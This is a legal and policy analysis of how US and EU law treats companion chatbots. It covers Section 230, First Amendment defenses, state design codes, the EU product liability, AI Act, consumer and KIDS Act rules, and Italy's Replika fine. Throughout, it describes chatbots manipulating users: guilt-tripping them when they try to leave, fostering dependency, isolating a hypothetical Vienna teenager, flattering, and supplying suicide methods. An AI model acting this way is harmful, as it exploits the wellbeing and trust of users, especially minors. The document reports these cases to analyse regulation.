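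Chatbot companies also lack social media companies' argument that users are addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that after losing in Los Angeles, Meta made this argument about the plaintiff in asking the judge to throw out the verdict. A person attached to a companion chatbot is mostly attached to text that the company's model generated.

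The best-known chatbot rulings do not settle whether Section 230 protects text generated by AI. Judge Conway did not decide the question in *Garcia*, where Character Technologies had relied on the First Amendment. OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia in 2025 on other grounds. OpenAI has also listed Section 230 among its defenses to the Raine family's pending claims. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside the law's protection, and the two legislators who wrote Section 230 have said the same, but these remarks do not bind courts.

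Congress could remove the doubt. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to claims over generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In August 2026 Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that Congress was still talking about reforming or repealing Section 230 while the courts steadily weakened it.

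### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

Masnick was responding to *California v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on August 10, 2026. Meta had asked a trial judge to dismiss many of the claims in the federal litigation over social media addiction. She ruled that Section 230 barred some claims over platform features but let others proceed. Meta appealed before trial, and TikTok joined the appeal.

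A party normally cannot appeal until a case ends. A narrow exception covers rulings that settle an issue conclusively, are completely separate from the merits, and would be effectively impossible to correct later. A ruling that denies someone a right not to stand trial can qualify, since holding the trial destroys the right. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services such a right.

The court disagreed. Its opinion, available on FindLaw, holds that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, so an appeals court can still apply it after a judgment. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. The judges in this case did not decide whether the trial judge had applied Section 230 correctly. She had expressed "skepticism" about the failure-to-warn claims and let them continue only "for now."

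A company that loses a Section 230 motion in a federal trial court on the West Coast must therefore usually hand over documents, let lawyers question its executives and perhaps go through a trial before it can appeal. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that this will make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Masnick considers early dismissal the main benefit of Section 230. EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

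The objection is strongest for small websites that host other people's posts and can't afford years of litigation. But a trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start, and can allow an early appeal on a doubtful legal question, though the judge in Meta's case declined to. The companies did lose the ability to appeal automatically, but the Ninth Circuit had never clearly said they had it.

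For chatbot companies, the main effect of the ruling is that they can't use a pretrial appeal to delay the trial. Meta, which appealed in 2024, had asked the court to postpone the trial until the appeal was over. Instead, the trial began eight days after the ruling, and Meta settled eight days after that. The suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate against OpenAI is in a federal court that must follow the Ninth Circuit, but the coordinated San Francisco cases are in state court, where different rules on appeals apply. Massachusetts' highest court, for example, allowed Meta an immediate appeal before rejecting its defense.

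### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output from government control "just as it does with any other expression." On this view, a state can't punish a chatbot's statements merely because officials consider them misleading or harmful. FIRE opposes many state chatbot bills, and one of its lawyers represented the technology trade association NetChoice in the litigation over California's design code.

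Companies and users can both invoke the First Amendment to defend a chatbot's output, even though the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights. The company can claim a right to express itself through its choices about training and instructions, and users can claim a right to receive information and ideas. The Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights in 1965 when it struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A user who asks a chatbot about abortion or religion has a similar interest in the answer.

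The contrary argument is that a language model's output expresses nobody's ideas. No one at the company chose the words "I'll be so lonely without you" or knew the model would generate them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in 2024, when she asked whether the First Amendment protects decisions a company has handed over to an AI system. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that companies should be held responsible for the harm their chatbots cause.

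The users' claim is harder to dismiss than the company's. If chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor, and users would lose information they had asked for. Appeals courts seem likely to protect at least some chatbot output.

First Amendment protection would not end every lawsuit, because some words are unlawful even when a person says them. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide. But in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, while leaving in place a ban on assisting it. A family with chat logs in which a bot supplied a method and urged its use would therefore have a better answer to a First Amendment defense than a family whose logs contain only months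 of gloomy conversation.

#### What the Garcia court decided

In May 2025, Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and other protected media. In her view, they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive in the same way.

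The judge left open whether chatbot output is speech. The company could have raised the defense again with more evidence, and she did not decide whether Garcia's claims would survive if it succeeded. The case settled in January 2026 before she resolved either question. Plaintiffs can cite the order to show that a free speech defense may fail early in a case, but the order doesn't establish that the defense would ultimately fail.

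### California's design code in court

The First Amendment has been a greater obstacle to a California statute, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The legislature passed the Act unanimously in 2022, modeling it on the UK Children's Code. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. Two courts have since ruled on it twice each.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
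|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Federal trial court | Blocked the whole Act |
| August 2024 | Ninth Circuit | Kept the block on risk assessments and related provisions, lifted most of the rest and returned the case |
| March 2025 | Federal trial court | Blocked the whole Act again, mainly because of how it defines the services it covers |
| March 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Kept the block on the rules about data use and dark patterns, lifted the rest and returned the case |

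The risk assessment requirement failed because it made companies consider whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and then reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit saw this as the state making companies form and report opinions about speech. The UK relies heavily on a similar assessment, but the First Amendment doesn't bind British regulators.

The outcome of the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) depended largely on NetChoice's choice to bring a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of its effect on one company. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the challenger must work out everything a law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. California pointed out that its Act might apply to ride-sharing, ticketing and payment apps that children use, where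 it might not affect speech at all, and NetChoice had gathered no evidence about those apps.

The rules on data use and dark patterns failed because they were too vague. They barred companies from using children's data, or designs that steer children's choices, in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The judges accepted that this would cover helping a predator find a child, but they could not tell whether it covered sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings, the harms most likely to come from a chatbot that pressures users to keep talking. The rules also referred to "a child," so a company with millions of users might be liable for one child's unusual reaction.

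The phrase "best interests of children" failed too. California argued that family courts use a similar standard. The judges replied that a family court studies one child's circumstances, while a company has to decide in advance what is good for every child who might use its service. The UK Children's Code has the same idea as its first standard, but breaking a standard there isn't automatically unlawful, whereas a company that misjudged it in California could face a penalty of up to $7,500 per child.

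Both sides claimed to have won. NetChoice called the ruling a major victory, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* pointed to the parts of the Act that could now take effect. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that even those parts might stay unenforceable for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary pause when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge.

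Holland & Knight also thinks the ruling could threaten other states' design codes that use the same terms. EPIC replies that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those terms, and that California could remove the vague words and keep the substance. Removing them would address the vagueness, but a clearly worded rule can still restrict speech.

#### What the rulings mean for Adam's Law

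After the litigation over California's design code, one provision of Adam's Law, the state's 2026 chatbot statute, looks safer and another looks open to challenge. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the code's age estimation rule partly because companies could avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. The safer provision of Adam's Law offers companies the same choice.

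Its risk assessments are more vulnerable because they resemble the duty that failed in 2024. California could argue that a chatbot company is testing its own product rather than judging its users' posts, as a social network would be. That difference is real, but it helps California less if a court decides that the chatbot's output is the company's speech.

### Age checks after Paxton

The Supreme Court made some age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Websites could use a government ID or data from transactions such as a mortgage. Pornography companies argued that the law burdened adults' right to see lawful material.

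Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most such laws fail. The justices instead applied the more lenient intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law, six to three. They reasoned that minors have no right to this material, and that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping it from minors.

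A state that requires proof of age for sexual role-play with a chatbot therefore has a fairly strong case. *Paxton* is much weaker support for requiring the same proof before a chatbot may offer opinions or flattery, because minors generally have a right to receive such speech.

Judges have not read the decision as approving every age check. In December 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge, blocked a Texas law requiring age checks and parental consent in app stores. He compared it to a law making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door, according to the Texas Tribune. The state appealed. But the Supreme Court had already let Mississippi enforce an age verification and parental consent law while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

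### Testing New York's bans

New York's law on companion features for minors seems more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than California's. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the statute identifies most of the "design features" it bans by the outputs they generate, such as flattery or emotional appeals. The state can call it a product safety law because it bans design features, but an official still has to read what the chatbot wrote to know whether the law applies. If chatbot output is speech, most of the bans are therefore content-based and would normally face strict scrutiny.

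The state would then need good evidence of harm to minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies showed a correlation with aggression and didn't prove that games caused it. The evidence on companion chatbots has a similar weakness, and the trials that do test causation had only adult participants. A challenger could also point to California's default settings, which parents can change, as a less restrictive way to protect children.

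The bans would not all do equally well. No court has yet tested any of these predictions.

| What New York bans for minors | Clear enough to follow? | Likely to survive strict scrutiny or avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit output | Yes | Probably, unless it reaches sex education |
| Promoting suicide or self-harm | Mostly | Probably |
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human | Mostly | Probably for deception, doubtful for a history role-play |
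| Using health information from an earlier session | Yes | Uncertain, though the state can defend it as a privacy rule |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Partly | Doubtful |
| Flattery | No | Doubtful |

Legislators made the flattery ban harder to defend while revising the bill. The January draft from the New York State Senate (2026) covered flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The final text dropped that condition, so it may cover harmless praise for an essay. Legislators also removed the draft's ban on a chatbot calling itself "I" or "me." That ban would have been easy to follow, but the state would have struggled to show that a pronoun harms children.

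The closest precedents come from Arkansas and favor a challenger. One state law prohibited social media platforms from using designs that could cause a user to commit suicide, buy drugs, or develop an eating disorder or an addiction. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports that a federal judge blocked it because its provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech." In April 2026 a judge blocked parts of another Arkansas law that made platforms strictly liable for practices that addict minors. Those parts were probably too vague, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026). Neither ruling binds a court in New York, and both concern social media, which differs from a chatbot that writes its own replies.

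Under these cases, a general ban on designs that harm children risks being too vague, while a precise list of forbidden messages is more obviously content-based. New York mostly chose the list, so companies don't have to predict how one unusual child will react. But the list may make the law easier to attack as a whole, because a challenger need only examine chatbots and a dozen features, not every app a child might use.

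On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a requirement that social media services display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). Twelve days later, Dickerson reported that NetChoice had also sued over the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive feeds (2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). Neither suit concerns the chatbot law, which appears to have faced no reported challenge by early December.

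A federal judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Government. The case could affect chatbots too, because many states require them to display notices. Courts are more tolerant of required disclosures that are short, factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI" probably qualifies, but a warning that companion chatbots damage teenagers' mental health would lead to a dispute over the science.

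### Why codes face the greater obstacle

So far, these defenses have hindered codes and statutes more than lawsuits. A trade association can challenge a statute before it takes effect, and one injunction can protect all its members. California's design code has been in court for four years and has not operated as the legislature intended. A company sued by a family usually raises the same defenses one case at a time, and the family can respond with a chat log showing what happened to their child.

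Section 230 is a weaker obstacle than the First Amendment to both rules and lawsuits when the company's own model wrote the harmful text. It can also override conflicting state statutes, but the trial court in the design code case found that NetChoice was unlikely to win on that ground, partly because the parties had barely argued it. The First Amendment is a more serious risk to lawsuits than *Garcia* might suggest. If an appeals court holds that chatbot output is protected speech, a family that won at trial could lose its verdict. Claims about missing age checks or ignored warnings would be safer than claims based only on what the chatbot said.

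Section 230 and the First Amendment are even less of an obstacle to state deception cases. A company's claim that its chatbot is safe for children is the company's own speech, so Section 230 doesn't apply, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

Codes can also be written to reduce the risk. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit upheld California's law on addictive social media feeds in 2025 but blocked a provision on displaying "like" counts. Johnson supported the design code in court for Common Sense Media. The Ninth Circuit later explained that the feeds law as a whole wasn't content-based, because it applied regardless of the kind of material a site carried. Limits on session length, late-night notifications and long-term memory have the same advantage, since an inspector can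 enforce them without judging what the chatbot wrote.

Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit against OpenAI to give other plaintiffs a model and to show lawmakers which alleged problems they might ban. Lawmakers should be careful about basing bans on the suit, because a law that forbids specific chatbot replies is content-based, even though a complaint can quote the worst of those replies as evidence of a defective design.

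## European Union law on defects, manipulation and data

A chatbot company can't rely on the First Amendment or Section 230 in a European court. EU law also protects free expression, but it allows proportionate limits for purposes such as protecting children, so lawmakers have more freedom to regulate what a chatbot does. The EU combines compensation after harm with rules that apply beforehand. Under its new liability law, a breach of a safety rule can help an injured person prove that a product was defective.

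The connection is of limited use so far because few safety rules fit companion chatbots. In early December 2026, no EU law in force specifically prohibited a chatbot from making a child emotionally dependent on it, but the European Commission had proposed one that would.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

A directive is an EU law that each of the 27 member states must write into its national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Even a careful manufacturer must pay for injury caused by its defective product.

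The directive lists software as a product, which settles a question still open in San Francisco. This includes stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that built a paid app on a volunteer's companion model would therefore be liable, but the volunteer would not.

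The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health," according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Depression diagnosed by a psychiatrist would count, but loneliness or grief over a deleted character probably wouldn't unless it developed into an illness. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses in discussing AI agents. Someone who spent €2,000 on virtual gifts for a chatbot would need to use consumer law.

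Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules until the company substantially modifies them, which it can do through a software update. Companies replace their language models often, so the new rules will probably cover most popular chatbots fairly soon. Lawyers may argue about whether smaller changes count as substantial, such as a rewritten instruction that makes a character more possessive.

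### A teenager's claim under the directive

Suppose a 15-year-old boy in Vienna downloads a new companion app in March 2027. An American developer sells it under its own brand and runs it on another company's language model. The chatbot character tells him that only she understands him and that it hurts her when he leaves. By September he has stopped seeing his friends and sleeps four hours a night. A psychiatrist diagnoses severe depression, and he spends three weeks in the hospital after harming himself.

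His parents can sue the developer as the manufacturer, and the supplier of the language model if the model was a defective component. The directive also makes an importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU liable, so that families don't have to pursue a company abroad. An app store can be liable too if it acts like a seller.

#### Whether the app was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, and the parents don't have to design a safer alternative. If the developer's updates made the character more possessive, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the app was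 safe at launch.

The developer would probably argue that words, rather than software, harmed the boy. It could cite a 2021 case in which an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, injuring a reader who followed the advice. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive likewise excludes information as such.

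The parents could answer that their complaint is about how an interactive program behaves toward a child over six months. That complaint fits the directive better than one about a misprint, because the developer chose the model, the character's instructions and the safeguards. But a judge would have to separate design from content, much as the court in *Garcia* did, and the directive doesn't specify how to do that for generated text.

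#### Getting the company's evidence

If the parents present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The chat log on the boy's phone and the psychiatrist's diagnosis would probably be enough. The parents could then ask for the character's standing instructions, the developer's safety tests with minors and its records of how long young users stay online. The court must limit disclosure to what is proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

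This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit can usually demand extensive evidence from each other before trial.

#### Presumptions of defect and causation

The parents still have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link. In certain situations, however, the directive requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link unless the company proves otherwise.

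| Situation | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the boy |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds its tests with minors |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The app breaks a ban on designs that make children dependent |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | Defect | The chatbot answers a homework question with instructions for self-harm |
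| The product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | Causation | Experts agree that this kind of pressure often leads to depression |
| Complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can trace how the model came to isolate him, but the evidence makes a link likely |

The presumption about typical injuries would be hard to use here. Most trials of companion chatbots have found little or no average harm, and all of them studied adults, so the developer could argue that depression isn't a typical result.

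The last presumption is more promising. Austrian courts normally require a high probability before they accept a fact, but here the parents would only have to show that a causal link is likely, without explaining how a language model works. The developer could still rebut the presumption, for example with school records showing that the boy was already seriously depressed in January.

If other people contributed to the injury, the developer still owes the boy full compensation. Bullying at school would therefore not reduce his award, although his own fault could.

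The presumption based on a broken safety rule would save the parents the most work, but the rule would have to be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of privacy law probably wouldn't qualify, because privacy law is meant to protect personal data, not to prevent depression. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is a better candidate, but it has its own demanding harm test.

If the parents win, they get compensation. The directive doesn't provide for an order to change the app, so the character could keep telling other boys that it hurts when they leave.

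### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Austria was late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4 that consultation on a draft law had ended on November 12 and the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks the new liability matters more to small developers than the AI Act does. That is plausible for companion apps, many of which come from small companies.

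If Austria still had no law implementing the directive when the boy was hurt, his parents couldn't enforce the directive against the developer, because directives bind states, not private companies. They could ask a judge to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive, as far as the Austrian law's wording allowed. They could also sue Austria for losses caused by the delay, though that would mean a second difficult lawsuit.

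The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to complement the product rules. It would have helped people bring claims based on a company's fault, including claims over harm that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. It would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

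In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and argues for trying again. Parliament's centrist parties disagree about that, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc 2026). One Green member dismissed the argument about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

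The withdrawal matters fairly little for the boy in Vienna, since the product rules cover his depression. It matters more for a user who has been distressed for months but has no diagnosis, because that user must rely on ordinary national law, with its usual burden of proof.

### Rules that apply before harm

Several EU laws limit what a company may do before anyone is injured. None of those in force was written mainly for companion chatbots.

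| Law | Most relevant limit | Maximum fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | €15 million or 3% | Applies since August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | No dark patterns on online platforms, and protection for minors | 6% | Applies fully since February 2024 |
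| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No misleading or aggressive practices | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in joint cross-border cases | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Lawful, transparent use of personal data | €20 million or 4% | Applies since 2018 |
| Digital Fairness Act | No dark patterns by any business selling to consumers | 6% | Proposed in November 2026 |
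| EU KIDS Act | No chatbot designs likely to make minors emotionally dependent | 6% | Proposed in September 2026 |

(Unless the table states otherwise, percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. Where the table gives a sum and a percentage, the higher one applies to large companies.)

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Either ban can apply to a system that has the effect of distorting behavior, even if the company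 didn't intend it.

The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but in them the Commission tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are, and whether small effects build up over time. The Commission also recognizes that a system that simulates emotions can foster an unhealthy attachment in children, but accepts that a companion may be human-like and engaging without breaking the law.

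Article 5 is hard to use against a chatbot that manipulates users into staying when they try to say goodbye, because an extra minute of chat doesn't meet the threshold of significant harm. A regulator could build a case around the boy in Vienna, but it would need much of the same evidence his parents would need.

The words "reasonably likely" allow a regulator to act before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company's own data showed that a possessive chatbot character kept thousands of 14-year-olds awake past 2 a.m. on school nights, and the company's staff had warned about the effects. A regulator could argue that serious harm was likely without identifying an injured child.

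Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that the ban on manipulation covers all AI systems. He is right that the ban applies even to low-risk chatbots. But according to the same article, many chatbots otherwise have only basic transparency duties, which leave many of the mental health concerns unaddressed. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also describes chatbots' obligations as minimal. Both criticisms are fair, because for many chatbots the Act provides little between a duty to give notice and a ban that applies only to manipulation involving significant harm.

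#### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI

Under Article 50, a company must design a chatbot so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Council of the EU's amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

The Act requires the notice no later than a person's first interaction with the system. It doesn't require a reminder every three hours, as New York does, or forbid a character from expressing affection. A company would risk breaking the rule if a character told users she was a real woman, but not if she said, "I'm an AI, and I'll be so lonely without you."

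### Why the Digital Services Act misses private chatbots

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans dark patterns with no "significant harm" threshold. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to protect their privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the Commission added more than 60 pages of guidelines, which recommend measures such as private accounts by default (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines also advise platforms not to switch on built-in chatbots automatically for minors.

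However, both articles apply only to online platforms, which store information from users and make it available to the public. A stand-alone chatbot that talks to one person in private doesn't do that. An app where people publish characters for strangers to use is probably a platform, at least for that part of the service. The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar gap.

Even a companion app that counts as a platform may escape these rules. Article 28 exempts micro and small companies, and Article 25 doesn't cover practices that consumer or data protection law already governs.

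CCDH (2026), a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, wants the Commission to classify large stand-alone chatbots as very large search engines. It also wants lawmakers to make chatbots a separate category when they review the DSA in 2027. Classifying them as search engines could happen sooner and would require their providers to assess risks to minors and to users' mental health. But it would leave out small companion apps, and Articles 25 and 28 still wouldn't apply because they don't cover search engines. A new category could solve both problems if lawmakers extended those articles to it.

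### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers every business that deals with consumers, including those that offer private chatbots. It prohibits misleading claims, aggressive practices that put undue pressure on a buyer, and direct appeals to children to buy something. A character that told a 14-year-old, "Subscribe, or I'll forget everything about us," would be easy to challenge under the directive.

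The directive protects economic decisions, so it is harder to apply when a chatbot pleads with a user to keep chatting for free. However, the Commission's 2021 guidance treats the decision to continue using a service as an economic decision. An authority could therefore argue that guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye is an aggressive practice, especially if the company earns money from the extra time. The authority would still have to show that the pressure was strong enough to affect the average consumer, or the average child if the company targets children.

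A 2024 Commission review found that the EU's main consumer laws remained relevant but didn't deal adequately with problems such as deceptive and addictive design, according to AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2005 directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the bill as a regulation, which applies in every EU country without separate national laws. The bill would also allow the Commission itself to investigate and fine companies in large cross-border cases.

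Article 10 of the bill would prohibit any business from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The wording is close to the DSA's, but the ban would also cover private chatbots. Unlike under the AI Act, an authority wouldn't have to prove significant harm.

It isn't clear whether a sentence that a model generates is part of how a company "operates" its interface. An emotional plea on a delete-account screen plainly is, but a company might say that the same plea in a conversation is content. The stronger reading is that a chatbot's conversation is its interface, because users have little else to interact with. Lawmakers could prevent years of litigation by saying so.

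The bill also blacklists some designs as always unfair, and the Commission could add others, such as guilt-tripping a user who tries to leave, without a full new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes over whether the Commission may extend outright bans this way, since EU treaties reserve the essential parts of a law for legislators.

Two smaller changes in the bill would affect companion apps. The first would extend the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgment is impaired by a serious misfortune. Most of the new chatbot laws protect only minors, but this change could protect a recently widowed man whose chatbot urges him to buy a more affectionate version of itself. The second would require apps that target minors, or that minors are known to use, to turn off virtual currencies for minors unless a parent agrees. This would limit the sale of virtual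 gifts for a character.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find many valuable ideas in the bill but question its scope, coherence and effectiveness in protecting people. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. Goodwin, writing a year before the proposal appeared, thought the law could enter into force by late 2027. The bill gives companies 12 months after that to comply, so even on that schedule it would not apply before late 2028.

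### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on September 17, 2026, addresses companion chatbots more directly. Article 14 deals with AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, though most of the attention went to the proposal's limits on social media accounts for children under 15.

Companies would have to avoid features and behaviors that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterward, although micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring. A chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games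 could not start automatically or appear prominently.

Announcing the bill, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh reads the text more narrowly, as a limit on designs that turn companionship into dependency. On that reading, a single "I missed you" would probably be lawful, but a character that said it every day and acted upset whenever the child left might be unlawful. New York's law could prohibit even the single message.

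The bill therefore deals with harm that builds up over months, which rules about single messages tend to miss. But nobody has defined the point at which attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a company must predict this before release. The bill also doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and affectionate without any instruction to be so.

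The memory rule is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can tell a test chatbot about a fear of the dark on Monday and see whether the chatbot mentions it on Tuesday. The safety exception also avoids the problem with New York's ban on using earlier disclosures.

The Commission could give companies a list of warning signs that a chatbot encourages dependency, such as presenting itself as irreplaceable, discouraging other friendships or pressuring a child to stay. These signs are observable, and researchers have already measured some of them. The general duty would still cover tactics not on the list.

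The bill sets a minimum age for social media but not for chatbots. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions whether the bill reflects how children use AI. In a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. That is a good reason to limit how chatbots respond to young children, but a weaker reason for a minimum age, which would also stop them from using chatbots for help with homework.

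Fines could reach 6% of turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). The bill needs the support of Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). If it passes, Article 14 could serve as the safety rule that a family like the one in Vienna must show was breached to get a presumption of defect.

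### Italy's case against Replika

The clearest European precedent on a companion app comes from data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, and must explain clearly what it does with the data. Each country has its own regulator, and Italy's is the Garante.

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and marketed its "virtual friend" as good for users' emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users can make the chatbot a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor.

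On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy, which meant suspending the service there. It cited risks to children. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no way to check users' ages at registration or during use. The GDPR allows a regulator to order such a block while it investigates, so the Garante didn't first have to prove that Replika had harmed a child.

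In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met certain conditions, which included adding an age check and improving its privacy notice.

The Garante issued its final decision on April 10, 2025, more than two years after the block. Its May 19 announcement, *AI*, lists three failures as of February 2023: Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of data, its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects, and it had no age verification. The Garante fined Luka €5 million, a quarter of the GDPR's fixed €20 million ceiling.

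The regulator also tested the age check that Luka had introduced since the block and found that it still had several flaws. It ordered the company to make its use of data comply with the GDPR. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board of EU data protection regulators, lists several legal provisions, including the duty to build data protection into a product's design.

At the same time, the Garante opened a second investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. It asked what kinds of personal data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data. According to a note on the announcement, an appeal against the fine is pending, so the €5 million may not be final. Because of the appeal, the Garante held back an additional penalty, the formal publication of its order.

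#### What the case limited

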